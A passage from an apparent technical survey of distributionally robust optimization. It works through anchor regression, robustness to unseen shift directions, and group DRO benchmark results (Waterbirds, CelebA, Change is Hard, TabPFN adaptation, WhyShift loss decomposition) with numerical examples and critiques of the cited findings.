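The proof of the first result uses combinations that may not describe real domains. With $\alpha = 1$ and a single parameter $\theta$, its two domain losses are $\theta^2$ and $\theta^4 + \theta^2/2$. The adversary can choose twice the first minus the second, which equals $1.5\,\theta^2 - \theta^4$ and is negative once $|\theta|$ exceeds about 1.22. The average squared error over real cases cannot be negative. The hardness proof does not have this problem, since its combined loss stays positive over the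 models the learner can choose.

These results don't show that ERM is the best choice for a hospital that has to deploy one model now. The learner in the game gets feedback from every domain and can update its model, and the "best single model in hindsight" may be poor. Every theorem is consistent with a single round at an all-rural clinic in which the existing model has an error of 30% and group DRO's choice has 15%. Neural networks also rarely have strongly convex losses.

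### Large shifts in known directions

Extrapolation works better when we know what makes domains differ. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method that uses a recorded variable $A$, the anchor, such as the clinic or batch a case came from. The anchor can influence the inputs, the label and unrecorded variables, but none of them influence it.

For a linear prediction $X^\top b$, let $r = Y - X^\top b$ be the prediction error, and let $P_A r$ be the part of it that the anchor predicts. If the anchor is the clinic, $P_A r$ is the average error at each clinic and $r - P_A r$ is each patient's difference from that average. Anchor regression minimizes

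$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets the price of errors that differ systematically between clinics:

- At $\gamma = 0$ these errors are free, and the method removes the anchor's influence from the data before fitting. Statisticians call this partialling out.
- At $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares.
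- As $\gamma \to \infty$ the method approaches instrumental-variables regression, which estimates the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the label only through the inputs.

The objective is also a worst case over a set of shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume a linear system in which the anchor shifts the variables by $MA$ for some matrix $M$. At a new clinic, a different shift $v$ takes the place of $MA$, and the ambiguity set contains every clinic whose shift satisfies

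$$v v^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top,$$

where $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues.

The proof uses the fact that, in a linear system, the error at the new clinic is a noise term plus $w^\top v$, where the vector $w$ depends on $b$. The expected squared error is therefore a constant plus $(w^\top v)^2$. In training, the average of the corresponding term $(w^\top MA)^2$ equals $\mathbb{E}[(P_A r)^2]$. Under the condition on $v$, the largest possible value of $(w^\top v)^2$ is $\gamma$ times this average.

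Their main example has two equally common settings, $A = 1$ and $A = -1$, and an unrecorded variable $H$:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1. Least squares gives 1.67, because $H$ raises both. The table shows the expected squared error if a new setting shifts $X$ by a fixed amount instead of by $A$.

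| Method | $\gamma$ | Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out | 0 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| Least squares | 1 | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression | 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Instrumental variables | $\infty$ | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With $\gamma = 5$, the guarantee covers shifts up to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, more than twice as large as any in training. The causal coefficient covers shifts in $X$ of any size, but it does worse than anchor regression for shifts below about 3.5.

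The shift in this example also changes $P(Y \mid X)$, because the average $H$ at a given value of $X$ is now different. Anchor regression can therefore cover a large concept shift without resorting to random guessing, because its uncertainty set allows only one pattern of change. How well each method performs depends heavily on that pattern. In a second example, where the shift acts on the unrecorded variable, Rothenhäusler and colleagues find that the causal coefficient does worse at every shift size than partialling out, least squares and anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$.

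The set contains only shifts in directions in which the anchor already moves the data. If the training clinics differ in blood pressure but not in weight, no value of $\gamma$ adds an independent shift in weight. A distance ball would include that shift, but *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) notes that a ball large enough for the relevant shifts may also contain changes that the process behind the data cannot produce.

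Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, get a similar result without assuming a linear causal system. They use the fact that the squared error of a linear prediction depends only on second moments, the averages of products of pairs of variables. Their set contains every distribution whose matrix of second moments is at most the average of two training environments' matrices plus $\gamma/2$ times a matrix built from their difference. The worst-case error over this set is exactly

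$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L_1(b) + L_2(b)\big) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,(b - b^\star)^\top G\,(b - b^\star),$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the errors in the two environments. The matrix $G$ measures how much the inputs' second moments differ between them, ignoring the sign of the difference. The coefficient vector $b^\star$ is one at which the gap $L_1 - L_2$ is stationary, meaning that small changes to the coefficients do not change the gap to first order.

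This places few requirements on the training data but strong ones on the target. For $b = b^\star$, the second term is zero at every $\gamma$, so the set always excludes environments in which $b^\star$ has a larger error than its training average. A new diagnostic rule could easily create such an environment.

### Directions not seen in training

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out how well any method can do when the target also moves in new directions. Their model is

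$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{\star\top} X_e + \xi,$$

where $A_e$ is the shift in environment $e$, and the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated. The coefficients $\beta^\star$ and the distribution of the noise are the same everywhere. The training environments reveal $\beta^\star$ only along the directions in which their shifts move the inputs. In every other direction, several values of $\beta^\star$ fit the training distributions equally well, and they imply different losses at the target.

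Kostin and colleagues take the worst case over these values as well as over the shifts. They have to assume a limit on the size of $\beta^\star$, since otherwise the worst case can be infinite. Let $C$ be the largest possible size of its unknown part, $\gamma'$ the largest squared shift in new directions, and $R^\top b$ the model's coefficients in those directions. The worst-case loss is then

$$\gamma'\big(C + \|R^\top b\|\big)^2 + \text{penalty for shifts in seen directions} + \text{loss on unshifted data}.$$

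The first term arises because, when an input moves by one unit, the label may move by up to $C$ in one direction while the prediction moves by $\|R^\top b\|$ in the other.

Suppose there is one input with a variance of 4, its distribution never shifted in training, and its true effect could be anything from $-1$ to 1. Least squares gives it a coefficient of 0.5 and has a squared error of 1 on unshifted data. Without the input, the error is 2. For a coefficient $b$ between 0 and 0.5, the worst case is

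$$\gamma'(1+b)^2 + 1 + 4(b - 0.5)^2.$$

The best coefficient is 0.5 if there is no shift, 0.2 at $\gamma' = 1$, and 0 once $\gamma'$ reaches 2. At $\gamma' = 4$, ignoring the input gives a worst case of 6, and the least-squares coefficient gives 10.

Kostin and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. For large enough shifts in new directions, the best model does not use those directions, and its worst-case loss still grows in proportion to $\gamma'$. If all shifts are in seen directions, the best achievable loss levels off as the shifts grow. Anchor regression and least squares usually put some weight on the new directions, so their worst-case losses grow faster than the best achievable one.

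One experiment used data from single cells in which individual genes had been switched off. In each of 28 problems, the methods predicted one gene's activity from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which one of those three genes was switched off. When the same gene was switched off in the test data, anchor regression and DRIG, a related method that also handles changes in variance, did best. When some test cells had a different gene switched off, both did worse than least squares. A predictor designed for shifts in directions not seen in training beat all three, and its advantage grew with the share of such cells.

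The experiment changed the directions while keeping the prediction task fixed, so its result is good evidence that they matter. But the theory covers only linear models with additive shifts, and someone still has to supply the limit on $\beta^\star$.

Information about directions can also come from sources other than training domains. *GRIT* (2025) uses pairs of cases that differ only in features the model should ignore, such as two scans of one patient from different machines. It splits the target loss into the source loss, the effect of changes in stable features, and the direct effect of changes in unstable ones. The pairs help identify unstable directions, so training can make the model less sensitive to them without target data. Even a model that ignores these directions completely can do worse if the stable features change, for example because more patients have a disease that is hard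 to see.

### Guarantees without a fixed boundary

A guarantee can also weaken gradually with distance instead of ending at the edge of a set. Li and colleagues analyse a method called robust satisficing, in which the user picks an acceptable loss $\tau$ and training looks for the model with the smallest constant $k$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \tau + k\,d(Q, P) \quad \text{for every distribution } Q.$$

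If $\tau$ is 0.10 and $k$ is 0.2, a hospital at distance 0.5 has an expected loss of at most 0.20. This bound covers any new hospital at a finite distance, but the user doesn't know the distance before seeing the hospital's data. The same $k$ also has to hold in every direction, including those in which hospitals never differ.

Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, aim for good average performance over a population of hospitals instead of protecting against the worst case. They assume that the training hospitals and the new one are random draws from that population. Hospitals may use different diagnostic criteria, so that no set of features has the same relation to the label at every hospital.

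To make predictions for a new hospital, Slavutsky and Blei give each hospital a random offset, estimate from the training data how much the offsets vary, and average over all the values that the new hospital's offset could take. Averaging the training hospitals' predictions would describe only those hospitals. A patient whose log-odds of disease are 2 at a typical hospital has an 88% chance of disease there, but if the offsets have a standard deviation of 2, the average chance over all hospitals is below 80%. The most likely diagnosis stays the same, but the prediction is less confident.

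This offers no protection to a particular hospital with unusual criteria, and it depends on the new hospital coming from the same population.

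## Experiments in which the kind of shift is known

With real data, it is usually hard to tell whether the target distribution lies in the ambiguity set. Some researchers therefore construct the shift themselves, or label what changed, and then compare DRO with ERM. These experiments can show how DRO's gain over ERM depends on the kind of shift, but not how often each kind occurs in practice, because the researchers chose what to change.

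Most of these experiments report worst-group accuracy, which for group DRO is the accuracy on the least favourable target distribution in its uncertainty set. The potential benefit of DRO is smaller when the shift is milder.

### Known groups in new proportions

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on shifts that its set contains. In each of their three datasets, some attribute of the input goes with the label in most training cases:

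- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.
- CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the model predicts whether the hair is blond. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men.
- MultiNLI contains 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually go with contradiction. Only 1,521 pairs combine such a word with implication.

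Each combination of attribute and label formed one group, and the groups were the same in training and testing. This is the most favourable case for group DRO, because the test measures what the method trains for.

The models were ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, both since superseded. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, first for ERM and then for group DRO.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
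|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0%, 76.9% | 41.1%, 41.1% | 65.7%, 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3%, 84.6% | 37.8%, 86.7% | not reported |
| Early stopping | 6.7%, 86.0% | 25.0%, 88.3% | 66.0%, 77.7% |
| Best settings for each method | 63.7%, 91.4% | 47.8%, 88.9% | 66.4%, 77.7% |

With standard settings, both methods fit nearly every training example, so group DRO had almost no training loss to reduce. The paper's text reports no improvement in this setting, which is right for CelebA and roughly right for MultiNLI, but its table shows a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds.

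The strong penalty and early stopping are forms of regularization, which keeps a model from fitting the training data perfectly. The gaps in those two rows are huge partly because regularization made ERM worse. The last row is a fairer comparison because it uses the settings that gave each method its best worst-group accuracy on validation data. In that row, group DRO gains 27.7 points over ERM on Waterbirds, 41.1 on CelebA and 11.3 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy in the training mix is lower than ERM's by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points.

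We can use these numbers to calculate how large a shift must be before group DRO is more accurate than ERM. Suppose a share $t$ of the target images comes from ERM's worst group and the rest from the training mix. On Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy is then $97.0 - 33.3t$ and group DRO's is at least $93.5 - 2.1t$, so group DRO is more accurate once $t$ exceeds about 11%. On CelebA the threshold is about 5%.

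Sagawa and colleagues tested a simpler method, which samples every group equally often in training. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On these image datasets, most of the gain therefore came from knowing the groups, and searching for the worst mixture of them added only a few points. The search mattered much more on MultiNLI, where equal sampling reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM.

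Group DRO also had a correction that equal sampling lacked. It adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of a group with $n_g$ cases, because small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

The validation data also helped, because each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water in the Waterbirds validation set, as in the test set. If the validation set had followed the training mix, it would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land, too few to choose settings reliably. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier in that situation, which is the usual one in practice.

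They also tried group DRO with the wrong groups. On CelebA they replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the right groups and 37.8% for ERM, all with the strong penalty.

Blond men are not a mixture of the 64 groups, because every mixture keeps the proportion of men fixed among blond people without lipstick who share the other four traits. Most of the gain therefore remained on a target that was outside the set, though probably close to it.

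### Four kinds of shift on twelve datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and trained over 10,000 models. (They cite an earlier comparison by Wiles and co-authors, which used four synthetic datasets and two real ones.) They distinguish four kinds of shift:

- Spurious correlation, where an attribute predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data.
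- Attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are much rarer in training than in testing.
- Class imbalance, where some labels are much rarer in training than in testing.
- Attribute generalization, where some attribute values in the test data never occur in training.

If each group is a combination of attribute and label, group DRO's uncertainty set contains the first three shifts, which only change the groups' proportions, but not the fourth.

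In the main comparison, however, the methods had no access to attributes, so group DRO could use only the labels as groups. Its set then contains any change in how common waterbirds are, but no change in how often waterbirds appear on land. The comparison also included DRO with a bounded-ratio set, which reweights individual cases. For each method, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings, chose the one with the best accuracy on the worst class in the validation data, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

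| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM | Group DRO over labels | Bounded-ratio DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 68.3% | 60.2% |
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1% | 73.1% | 75.5% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 50.1% | 59.2% | 50.2% |
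| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Class imbalance | 80.4% | 83.7% | 65.6% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Both imbalances | 41.7% | 74.7% | 50.2% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Both imbalances | 63.2% | 61.5% | 62.9% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 64.1% | 48.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 67.4% | 68.0% |
| ImageNetBG (objects) | Attribute generalization | 76.8% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
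| Living17 (animals) | Attribute generalization | 27.7% | 31.1% | 27.3% |
| NICO++ (objects) | Attribute generalization, both imbalances | 35.0% | 31.1% | 27.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlation and class imbalance, but help little with attribute imbalance and not at all with attribute generalization. Class imbalance alone explains most of this pattern for group DRO. Group DRO gained at least 4 points on three datasets with spurious correlation, all of which also have class imbalance. On MetaShift, which has only spurious correlation, it gained 1.0 point, about the size of the variation between runs. It did slightly worse than ERM on the two datasets with only attribute imbalance. One would expect these results from an uncertainty set that contains only changes in label frequencies.

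CivilComments doesn't fit the pattern, because it has class imbalance but group DRO lost 1.7 points on it, though that loss is within the reported variation. Much of group DRO's average gain comes from CheXpert, without which the gain falls from 4.6 points over 12 datasets to 2.0. Simply sampling each class equally often gave almost the same average accuracy as group DRO, 64.3% against 64.5%.

Bounded-ratio DRO averaged 57.8%, below ERM's 59.9%. Its set can contain any change in proportions only if the limit on the ratio is loose enough. A target of only waterbirds on land has a ratio of $4{,}795/56 \approx 86$, which requires $\alpha \le 0.012$. The search drew $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 1 on a logarithmic scale, so each draw had about a 3% chance of being small enough. For the smallest group in MultiNLI, no value in the range was small enough. A smaller $\alpha$ might not have helped much,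 because it would also have made the worst case more pessimistic.

### The same data with attributes known

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with attributes available, so that group DRO could use combinations of attribute and label. The table shows group DRO's gain over ERM in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Groups are labels | Groups are attribute-label combinations |
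|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +4.0 | +9.5 |
| CelebA | +10.7 | +26.4 |
| CivilComments | −1.7 | +6.9 |
| MultiNLI | −2.3 | +9.2 |

This is some of the best evidence that the choice of uncertainty set matters, because the data and the shift are the same in both columns. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, DRO goes from hurting performance to clearly improving it once the set contains the shift.

The selection rule also differs, though. When attributes were known, Yang and colleagues chose the settings that did best on the test set, to find the best performance each method could reach. Bounded-ratio DRO doesn't use attributes in training, so any change in its results comes from selection. Its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 63.0% on MultiNLI and from 62.9% to 68.7% on CivilComments. Selection could therefore explain part of group DRO's improvement too, but probably not most of it on MultiNLI, where Sagawa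 and colleagues found a gain of 11.3 points without selecting on the test set.

The results also partly replicate the earlier experiments. Group DRO reached 89.0% on CelebA and 76.0% on MultiNLI, both within 2 points of the original figures, but only 78.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% in the original. The difference is probably due to regularization. For image models, Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size but not the penalty on large weights, and their result is close to the 76.9% that Sagawa and colleagues got with standard settings. So group DRO can gain about 10 points or almost 30 on the same covered shift, depending on the training settings.

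The rule for choosing among trained models can matter just as much. On average over all 12 datasets, choosing by overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 10.2 points below the best available, compared with 2.4 points below when choosing by worst-class accuracy. On CheXpert, the gap from choosing by overall accuracy was 30.9 points. Selecting models by overall accuracy could easily hide the difference between DRO and ERM.

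Yang and colleagues also found that, across methods, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of predictions of a label that are correct. On CelebA with attributes known, group DRO's lowest precision for either label was 61.5%, compared with 76.4% for ERM. Group DRO correctly classifies more of the blond men but presumably also labels more dark-haired people as blond.

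### Attribute values missing from training

Three of the 12 datasets test attribute generalization. ImageNetBG tests whether a model still recognizes nine kinds of object when the backgrounds change. Living17 tests 17 classes of living things on subclasses that the training data leave out. NICO++ shows 60 classes of object in settings such as grass, water and dim light. Yang and colleagues removed every combination of class and setting with fewer than 75 images from its training data. Each setting still occurs in training with other classes, so only the combination is new.

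Group DRO scored 0.4 points lower than ERM on ImageNetBG, 3.4 higher on Living17 and 3.9 lower on NICO++, which averages to 0.3 lower. Bounded-ratio DRO did worse than ERM on all three. The averages for both methods fit the theory, since reweighting can't add cases that are missing from the training data.

The individual changes on Living17 and NICO++ are weak evidence. All 17 classes in Living17 are equally common, so sampling each class equally often has the same objective as ERM. That method still scored 31.4%, slightly more than group DRO, so a different way of drawing training batches seems to be enough to produce a gain of this size. On NICO++, each combination has 50 test images, so an accuracy of 35% has a standard error of almost 7 points.

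Yang and colleagues found the same pattern without using DRO. They split each network into a feature extractor and a classifier, then trained one or the other on balanced data. Training the classifier on balanced data improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1% relative to ERM under spurious correlation and by 11.9% under class imbalance. Under attribute generalization, training either part on balanced data lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4%.

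A case missing from the training data may still resemble examples from pretraining, the network's initial training on a large general dataset. With one type of image network, ERM's worst-group accuracy on NICO++ rose from 33.3% to 50.0% when pretraining used 14 million images instead of 1.2 million. No method in the main comparison beat ERM by more than 3 points on this dataset. Pretraining can give the model features that work on the missing combinations, although it doesn't put those combinations into a DRO set.

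### A shift inside the groups

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* tests group DRO on a change in the mix of people within each group, a shift that group DRO's uncertainty set excludes. The data come from Adult, a dataset of 47,621 people labeled by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Three race categories and two income categories make six groups, which range from 501 to 30,301 people. Every level of education is equally common in the training data, while the test data keep the natural proportions.

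The training and test groups are defined the same way, but the education mix within each group differs between training and test. The paper's method places a Wasserstein ball around each group's distribution and takes the worst mixture of the groups. The comparison covers ten runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| Wasserstein DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
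| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with a ball around each group | 71.5% | 61.3% |

Most of the difference between ERM and group DRO probably has little to do with education. A model that predicts a low income for everyone is right about everyone in three groups and wrong about everyone in the other three, so its accuracy averages 50% across the groups and is 0% in the worst one. The results for ERM and for Wasserstein DRO without groups are close to this. Group DRO avoids this failure by giving more weight to high earners, which is a change in label frequencies that its uncertainty set covers.

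Comparing the last two rows is more informative about the shift inside groups. The balls add 5.2 points of worst-group accuracy, a little over two standard errors if the reported margins are standard deviations across runs. But the table uses the best-performing value of the penalty on moving cases, and the experiments section describes no validation data for choosing it.

It is also unclear whether the gain came from covering the change in education. According to the paper, a high penalty makes the new method approach ordinary group DRO. Yet the method's worst-group accuracy stayed above 58% across the whole range of penalties, so enlarging the balls changed it by only a few points. The training data already contain every level of education, so a set that reweights people within each group could cover this shift more directly.

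A second experiment varied the share of test cases above an education threshold from 10% to 90%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy stayed around 40–45%, while the method with balls reached 60–63%. These results are hard to reconcile with the first experiment, though on their own they would be much stronger evidence for the balls. The natural population also includes people above and below the threshold. Unless the share above it falls outside the 10–90% range, one of the test mixes should resemble the natural population, and group DRO should score about 56% on that mix.

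### Groups estimated from the training data

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, tested DRO on much newer models, called tabular foundation models, without giving it the test groups. These models take a table of labelled cases as input and use it to predict the label of a new case. The main one in the study, TabPFN, does this by giving each labelled case a weight and adding up the weights for each label.

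In a simulation, two majority groups each made up 45% of the training data and two minority groups each made up 5%. In the test data, all four were equally common, and the distribution within each group didn't change. TabPFN's accuracy was about 66% averaged over the groups but about 31% on the worst one. For the median test case from a minority group, 23% of the weight went to labelled cases from the same group. Adaptation with group DRO raised this share to 56%, but lowered it from 97% to 64% for majority cases.

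Kim and colleagues then used five real datasets, including Adult, for which they estimated the groups by clustering the training cases within each label, using the features that TabPFN computes. They applied group DRO to the clusters, updating only 8,320 (0.016%) of the model's parameters. They chose among the resulting models by accuracy on the worst estimated group in the validation data. The test groups were combinations of a recorded attribute and the label, and neither training nor model selection used those attributes.

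Adaptation raised TabPFN's worst-group accuracy, averaged over the five datasets, from 47.9% to 72.6%. To separate the effect of the objective from that of further training, Kim and colleagues also updated the same parameters with ERM, which gave 47.3%. They repeated this comparison for four other choices of parameters to update, and DRO beat ERM by at least 20 points each time. In four other tabular models, the adaptation raised worst-group accuracy by 15 to 22 points.

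These results show that the large gains on covered shifts were not limited to ResNet-50 and BERT, and that group DRO can work without access to the attributes that define the test groups. However, each estimated group, like each test group, contains only one label, so the DRO set contains all changes in label frequencies. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from balancing the labels, as it did in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

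A second version of the method, which uses a different set, divides or samples the training data into several subsets, gets TabPFN's predictions from each, and lets the adversary choose how to mix those predictions. The adversary can also move each case a limited distance in TabPFN's feature space. This version averaged 69.3% on the five datasets.

Kim and colleagues also predicted incomes from US census survey data, both in the state used for training and in a new one. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

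| Training state, test state | TabPFN | Estimated groups | Mixed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Arizona | 59.9% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| Michigan, Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Massachusetts, Massachusetts | 77.0% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| Arizona, Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Michigan, Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| Massachusetts, Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |

The average gain from estimated groups was 4.3 points when the model was tested in the same state and 4.2 points when it was tested in a new one. For the version with mixed predictions, the gains were 4.4 and 7.7 points. So moving to a new state didn't remove the gain, even though no guarantee covers that case. The experiment doesn't show what changed between the states. If it was mainly the proportions of similar groups, the new state may have been close to the set of distributions the method protects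 against.

The training state made more difference than whether the test state was new. Both versions did worse than the original TabPFN when the training data came from Massachusetts, even when the test data did too. A result that Kim and colleagues prove suggests why. When only the proportions of the groups change, a model's expected loss can rise by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |q_g - p_g| \cdot \big(\max_g L_g - \min_g L_g\big),$$

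where $p_g$ and $q_g$ are the shares of group $g$ in the source and target and $L_g$ is the model's loss on that group. A model that does about equally well on every group has little to fear from such a shift. In Massachusetts, TabPFN's worst-group accuracy was only 6 points below its average over groups, compared with 18 points in Arizona. DRO had a much smaller gap to close there, and the adaptation lowered the average over groups as well.

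## What shifts between real datasets consist of

When a model does worse at a new hospital, the patients, the equipment and the doctors' habits may all differ from those in the training data. Researchers didn't choose these differences, so they have to estimate which kind of shift made the model worse. Cai and colleagues devised a method that uses labelled cases from both source and target to split the rise in a trained model's loss between changed inputs and concept shift.

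### Splitting the rise in loss

Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on source cases with input $x$, and $R_Q(x)$ its average loss on target cases with the same input. The difference between the two reflects concept shift, but one can compare them only at inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore average the comparison over a shared distribution $S$ with density

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

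where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the inputs in source and target. The shared density is high where both datasets have many cases and zero where either has none. The rise in loss then breaks into three steps:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs, source to shared}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{concept shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs, shared to target}}.$$

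Suppose the clinic records where patients live, and the share of rural patients rises from 10% to 50%. The existing model's error stays at 5% on urban patients, but a new strain of disease raises its error on rural patients from 30% to 40%. The shared distribution is 21% rural.

| Mix of patients | Rural share | Average error at the old rates | Average error at the new rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
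| Shared | 21% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Target | 50% | 17.5% | 22.5% |

The error rises by 15 points, from 7.5% to 22.5%. In the decomposition, changing the mix from source to shared at the old rates adds 2.6 points, switching to the new rates then adds 2.1, and changing the mix from shared to target adds the remaining 10.3.

With many input variables, one can't estimate the densities directly, so Cai and colleagues train a domain classifier to estimate the probability that a case came from the target. If it is trained on equal numbers of source and target patients, it should give a rural patient a probability of $0.5/(0.1+0.5) = 83\%$ and an urban one $0.5/(0.9+0.5) = 36\%$. Weighting each source case by this probability, and each target case by the probability that it came from the source, makes both datasets follow the shared distribution.

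These weights lie between 0 and 1 before rescaling, so a few unusual cases are less likely to dominate the estimate than with the density ratio $q/p$, which has no upper limit. The method needs enough labelled target cases to evaluate a model, but it doesn't need enough to train one.

The three terms correspond roughly to different ambiguity sets. If the first is large, the target has more of the hard cases that the source already contains, and reweighting sets are designed for this kind of shift. A large third term suggests that the target has cases that are rare or absent in the source. A reweighting set must be very large to contain the target if those cases are rare, and can't contain it if they are absent. Concept shift requires a set in which the labels can change.

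### What the decomposition leaves out

Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment from census data on people aged 25 or younger, then tested it on the general population. The decomposition correctly attributed the drop in performance to the changed inputs, mostly through the third term. But the source has no older people, so the shared distribution contains only young people. The concept-shift term would therefore be zero even if the relation between inputs and employment were quite different among older people.

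Even when the inputs overlap, some concept shift can be counted in the third term, because that term uses the target's error rates. The clinic's third term is 10.3 points, and it would be 2.9 points lower if the rural error had stayed at 30%. The share of the clinic's rise in error attributed to concept shift therefore depends on the mix used to measure it. It is 14% on the shared mix, 7% on the source mix and 33% on the target mix. Cai and colleagues report that other formulas for the shared distribution led to similar qualitative conclusions.

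The terms also measure how much a shift harms one particular model, not how large the shift is. The concept-shift term can be zero even when every patient's chance of disease has changed, because the change may make some patients easier to diagnose and others harder.

Within these limits, the diagnosis can still help identify the right remedy. In a second version of the age experiment, the training data included older people but overrepresented young people. The first term was larger than before, and reweighting the training data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data had no older people, the remedy was to collect data on all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. DRO would have had to protect against the overrepresentation of young people without knowing the target's age mix.

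### The WhyShift benchmark

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the decomposition to WhyShift, a benchmark of five tabular datasets, three from US census surveys and two on traffic. The tasks are to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has public health insurance or recently moved house, whether a road accident is severe, and whether a taxi ride lasts at least 30 minutes. Most of the shifts are between states or cities, and some are between years.

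The main finding is that concept shift accounts for most of the lost accuracy in most source-target pairs, but the paper gives different figures for how many. According to its introduction, the accuracy drop is "primarily" due to concept shift in 80% of the 169 pairs where the drop exceeds 8 percentage points. Later, the paper reports that concept shift accounts for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs and more than 60% in 70.2%.

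The number 169 is doubtful. It is also the total number of pairs in the natural settings that the paper focuses on, and one of those has a drop of only 6.4 points. No whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2% or 70.2%, so these percentages must come from a different total. This doesn't affect the main finding, since both versions put concept shift well ahead.

The narrowness of the sample is a more serious problem. About 150 of the 169 pairs test a model trained in one of three states (California, Mississippi or Nebraska) elsewhere in the census data. If California's economy is unusual, that affects 50 pairs. The percentages describe these few source states better than they describe tabular data in general.

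Liu and colleagues chose seven pairs that cover a wide range. The drops in the table are for XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The last column gives the $R^2$ for predicting target accuracy from source accuracy across all the models they trained, where 1 is perfect prediction.

| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | $R^2$ |
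|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | New York in 2010, in 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger, older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

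The last pair is artificial. Liu and colleagues drew 80% of the source data from younger Californians and 80% of the target data from older ones, because they found few natural shifts that consisted mainly of changes in the inputs. The only ones they found were between different years.

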